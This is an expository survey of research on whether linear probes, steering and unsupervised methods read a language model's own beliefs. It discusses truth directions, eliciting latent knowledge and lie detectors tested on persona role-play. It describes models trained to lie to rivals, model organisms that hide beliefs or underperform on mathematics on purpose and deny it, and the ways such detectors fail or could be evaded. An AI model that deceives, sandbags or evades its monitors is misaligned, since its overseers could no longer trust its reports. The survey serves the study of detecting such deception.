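Marks and Tegmark first had to find where in the model to intervene. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then on the false one that Chicago is in Canada, and copied activations from the first run into the second, one token and one layer at a time. Copying at any of three places made the model favour "TRUE": the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They chose to intervene at the end of the statement, because the model has read the whole statement by then but has not yet reached the point of answering.

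There they added a truth direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones. They scaled each direction so that, as its own probe scores them, the shift turns the average false statement into the average true one. Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. The normalized indirect effect of the shift on false statements is

NIE = (PD for shifted false statements − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

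If PD is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises PD for false statements to 0.59, the NIE is 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. An NIE of 0 means the shift has no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The NIE for true statements is calculated the same way, with true and false swapped.

The results for the 13B model, all measured on Spanish translations, were:

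| Direction fitted to | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

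This is stronger evidence than the TruthfulQA results. A direction fitted to statements about cities changed verdicts about Spanish vocabulary, so neither the topic nor the phrasing can explain the effect. Mass-mean directions also had much more influence than logistic directions that classified the translations about equally well, as expected from the earlier example with an unrelated feature.

The direction for likely text is harder to explain, because it failed as a general classifier of truth yet moved false statements 70% of the way to true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and likelihood match closely in the translations, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer. Steering negated translations, where the likely ending is usually false, could test this explanation. In the 70B model, the likelihood direction was weaker than the direction from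 cities and their negations at turning true statements false (0.27 against 0.95).

In the two "larger than" rows, by contrast, adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on translations but cut its effect on false translations from 0.71 to 0.26. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a direction steers the model.

### From steering to belief

Steering can show that something along a direction influences a model's output, but it doesn't identify what that is. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of mutually perpendicular directions that control yes-or-no answers about simple facts. They removed a direction r of length 1 from the activations x by computing x − r(r·x), and counted how often the answer to a true statement became "No". In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, removing random mixtures of up to five such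 directions changed the answer to "No" at least 97% of the time. If five perpendicular directions all have this effect, the effect doesn't single out any one of them as the model's representation of truth.

Their search also favored directions that turned "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed. A direction that only made the model more likely to answer "Yes" would meet this criterion too. Marks and Tegmark's result is less open to this objection, because their directions came from statements with no question attached.

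A shift of fifteen standard deviations moves a head's activations far outside their normal range, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally uses that direction. Smaller shifts seem to retrieve little hidden knowledge. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effect was minimal on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The effect was largest where the model was already confident of the right answer, and it came from lowering the wrong answer's probability.

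Some uses of steering don't depend on what the direction represents. *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty* (2025) describes using steering to generate a more honest version of a model's response, then giving it to a second model that judges the original. The comparison helps the judge notice flattery and manipulation it would otherwise miss. The steered response only has to be more candid than the original for this to work.

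Steering falls short of what eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires for the same reason probing does. On uncontroversial statements, shifting a model's activations along a "people would believe this" direction could change its answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" just as well as shifting them along a "this is true" direction.

TruthfulQA comes closer to separating truth from opinion, since its questions target false beliefs that many people hold. But its true answers are those a well-informed person would give, so shifting activations along a direction for informed opinion would also raise a model's score.

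## Testing whether a probe reads the model's own belief

A probe might be reading at least four different things: the truth, what people think, what the speaker in the text thinks, or the answer the instructions call for. To find out which, researchers need cases where these differ. In the table below, the first three cases come from experiments published in 2026, and the last is the theft in the Alignment Research Center's vault example.

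| Case | Truth | People's view | Speaker's view | Instructed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival asks the model for a secret flag, which is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A model playing a flat-earther says whether the Earth is round | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A model playing Nora, who believes 7 × 6 = 13, works out 7 × 6 | 42 | 42 | 13 | None |
| After an unseen theft, is the diamond still there? | No | Yes | None | None |

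People know the truth in the first three cases, which is hard to avoid because someone has to mark the answers. A probe that tracks informed human opinion would therefore pass all three. These tests can detect a probe that follows the speaker or the instructions, but not one that acts as a human simulator, which is the danger in the last case and the problem that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is about.

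### The ally and the rival

The secret flag comes from *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt states the flag, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter from a code that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter comes next.

A truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer are identical if both are trained only on ally trials, where the two labels match. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer always sum to 1. For example, if it scores 0.25 for truth, it scores 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

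In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B was trained with rewards to play the game until it answered every rival falsely. At the model's final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth when tested on rivals. A probe trained on allies and rivals together, with the true flag as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

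High accuracy on ally trials doesn't show which kind of probe one has. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained under different system prompts both classified every held-out ally trial correctly when tested under one of those prompts. On the rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Training on both groups requires labelled examples of the model deceiving rivals, which nobody has for a model they haven't yet caught doing so. The probe might also have been reading a stored copy of the flag, since the prompt states it. In another version, where Gemma had to work out the flag by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, although no model lied reliably in that version. The model also may not use what the probe reads. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the direction from both groups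 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with questions about the world and about arithmetic. The researchers fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". For example, when "Bob" appears, the models accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so they label 23 + 45 = 78 true. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, they answer based on whether it is east of Greenwich.

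Mallen and colleagues trained probes in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Every AUROC here measures how well a probe predicts the correct answer. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers to a question, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

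In a harder test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method reached an average AUROC of 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found the same pattern, with ally-trained probes reading the true flag in middle layers and reversing only in later ones.

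Of all the experiments here, this one most closely imitates ELK. As in the vault, trusted labels exist only for easy cases, and the probe has to work on hard ones where the model's output is wrong. Three differences make it easier than the real problem:

- People know the answers to even the hardest questions, so the test can't separate truth from informed opinion.
- The fine-tuning changed the models only lightly, which may have left their original knowledge in place. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the best method's share on the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (without the largest model).
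- Several datasets ask "Does Bob think that...", so a wrong answer about a city can be a right answer about Bob. The model has no reason to hide anything.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without extracting the correct ones. They took a question's probe scores across all layers and measured how far these were from the usual scores on Alice's easy questions. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method required no examples of Bob's mistakes, but it can only detect that something is unusual.

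### Searching for truth without labels

The probes in these tests learned from labels, which limits them to what people can check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses logical consistency instead of labels. Burns and colleagues worried that models trained on human ratings may learn to make errors the raters can't detect. A method without labels wouldn't inherit those errors, and Burns's companion essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, suggests it might even recover superhuman beliefs.

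CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It normalises the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, which removes most of the difference due to the final word. Then it looks for a linear probe that minimises

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the two texts. The first term asks the two probabilities to sum to 1, and the second penalises sitting on the fence. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss almost unchanged, so a few labels are still necessary to decide which end of the direction means "true".

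Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that probes that track something other than knowledge can also minimize this loss. For example, a probe could track only whether a question has an even number of words. It would output 0 for the "Yes" text and 1 for the "No" text when the number is odd, as in "Are cats mammals?", and the reverse when it is even. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. The same construction works for any other yes-or-no property of a question.

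The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them, since a linear probe can only pick up information available in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly using DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead identified perfectly which word had been added.

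Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with an opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", in a prompt that called Alice an expert whom everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. They seem to be reading someone else's belief, though the researchers point out that they might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the one at the end of the text. To avoid that problem, the researchers used a subtler prompt that showed Alice answering questions about companies wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer on new questions about companies. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

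*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how CCS depends on the unstated assumption that, once normalisation has removed the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

Results on the quirky models are more mixed. CCS probes trained on Alice's easy questions rarely followed Bob's mistakes, and they recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, as its inventors intended, the recovery fell to 15%. The method did best when trained on questions people could have labelled anyway, which removes much of its appeal for ELK.

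Adding more logical constraints may not help identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect a capable model to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs are also roughly consistent, so they could satisfy the same constraints. In later work on elicitation without labels, Wen, Ankner and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation* reports an algorithm that does about as well on TruthfulQA and a set of mathematics problems as training on human labels. People can check the answers in both, so these results don't show whether the algorithm would reveal beliefs that people can't check.

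### What would count as a belief

If no single training method guarantees a belief probe, one can instead ask what a representation must do to deserve the name. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
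| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Paris is in Japan" scores as true |
| Coherence | It respects logic and survives rewording | A statement and its negation both score as true |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | The direction reverses between numbers and cities |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write | Changing it leaves the output as it was |

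Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Coherence lets us describe the model as having a single view of the world. Uniformity matters partly for a practical reason, because without it nobody could read the model's beliefs on subjects where the answers are unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use criterion with a person who wants to stay dry in the rain. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella as well as change its verdict on the statement.

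Accuracy and coherence together don't show that a probe reads the model's own belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties can match truth on the datasets people are able to label. The same problem applies to coherence, because what most Westerners believe is about as coherent as what is true.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four standards to linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed their behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Coherence was only moderate. Truth directions were consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on varied data. Attention heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard take the findings to support the view that language models can have beliefs under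 some standard philosophical accounts.

These findings make it less likely that truth probes read only surface features of a sentence. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that the probes read a representation of what well-informed people believe, because such a representation would be accurate, fairly coherent and useful on almost any subject.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the whole approach because they consider attempts to match internal representations with beliefs and desires too fragile. They want interpretability to start from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein chose to examine internal representations because behaviour seemed the weaker evidence. A person who would rather get a dollar if P is true than if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely, but that inference is harder to make about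 a language model because it can't receive the dollar.

### Personas with false beliefs

Role-play separates the model's usual answers from those of the character it plays. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas. The personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. The researchers define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as the assistant when it has no incentive to lie. A persona's false answer counts as a lie under this definition, even if it is sincere in character.

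Von Klinski and colleagues found that most of the earlier probes they tested did well when each answer appeared under the prompt that had produced it. In that setup, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows an assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers removed this shortcut by placing both answers under the persona prompt.

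They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. The model gets a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The probe then scores "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and "[11]", which is false but obedient. The results for Llama 3.3 70B include these AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
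|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements, negations and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the second row resembles the honesty vector used for steering. Its collapse is consistent with the suspicion that such a vector represents a role or an instruction. The third probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) and reads activations at the model's yes-or-no reply to that question.

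Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly, so the true answer is not always the obedient one. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, but its training data included no personas, and it still did better on them than any other probe. Its AUROC for personas was at least 0.900 across all three models.

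This is good evidence that a carefully trained probe can track the assistant's view instead of the persona's, but the training probably didn't remove every confusion. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the tests for obedience, likely text and a persona's private belief. Yet its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers appeared under the persona's prompt, so something else must have caused its errors.

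### Models trained to lie

Safety researchers worry most about lies a model learns in training, which may not leave a visible trace in the text the way a prompt telling it to lie does. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared these with lies told on instruction.

The tests of prompted lies used 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four lie detectors worked better on more capable models. The tests of trained lies used 13 model organisms built from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type believes that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. Another type deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English and denies it.

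Three of the detectors don't read the model's written reasoning. The table gives their median results, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.50:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
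| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling an answer a lie. It fell less steeply than balanced accuracy for both probes, so thresholds that no longer fit probably explain part of the failure. Even so, an AUROC of 0.75 means that when a probe scores a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen honest answer, it rates the honest answer as more likely to be the lie about a quarter of the time.

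Training explains only part of the decline. Cooney and colleagues also prompted the original models to keep the secret about gender. The instruction-trained probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, which suggests that they don't work on this type of lie at all. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning is the more likely reason for its decline.

The fourth detector, a judge model that reads the written reasoning as well as the answer, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. This figure overstates the judge's ability because the test included only lies that a reader of the reasoning could catch. Cooney and colleagues had discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, to make sure that the organisms believed the opposite of what they said.

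A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Poor results on such organisms may therefore be weak evidence against a detector. Cooney and colleagues also tested whether their own organisms' beliefs affected their behavior on unfamiliar tasks. The better of the two Qwen models acted on its belief about the user's gender in 78% of these tasks.

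However, the check is circular, because showing that a model believes something it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method already exposes, which excludes any belief hidden from every available method. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may still be useful as one auditing tool among several, but that researchers are far from being able to make high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

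One way to reduce the circularity is to establish what a model knows before it is made to hide it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for signs of recognition. The paper counts a multiple-choice answer as known if the model gives it under honest conditions, then uses the model's activations to identify which option it recognises while concealing the answer. Across eight models told to answer wrongly, this method identified the hidden answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

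Dingeto ran a control for the confusion between belief and output in the ally and rival game. When the control separated the two, an ordinary probe that had scored 0.985 by reading the model's output fell to chance, while the recognition method still worked. The method also distinguished hidden knowledge from forgotten knowledge. In models whose developers had removed the knowledge, recognition fell to the level seen on questions whose answers the model had never known. Here too, the method identifies correct exam answers, which people already know.

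A model can be trained to evade a probe, but neither Dingeto nor Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on models trained to evade them.
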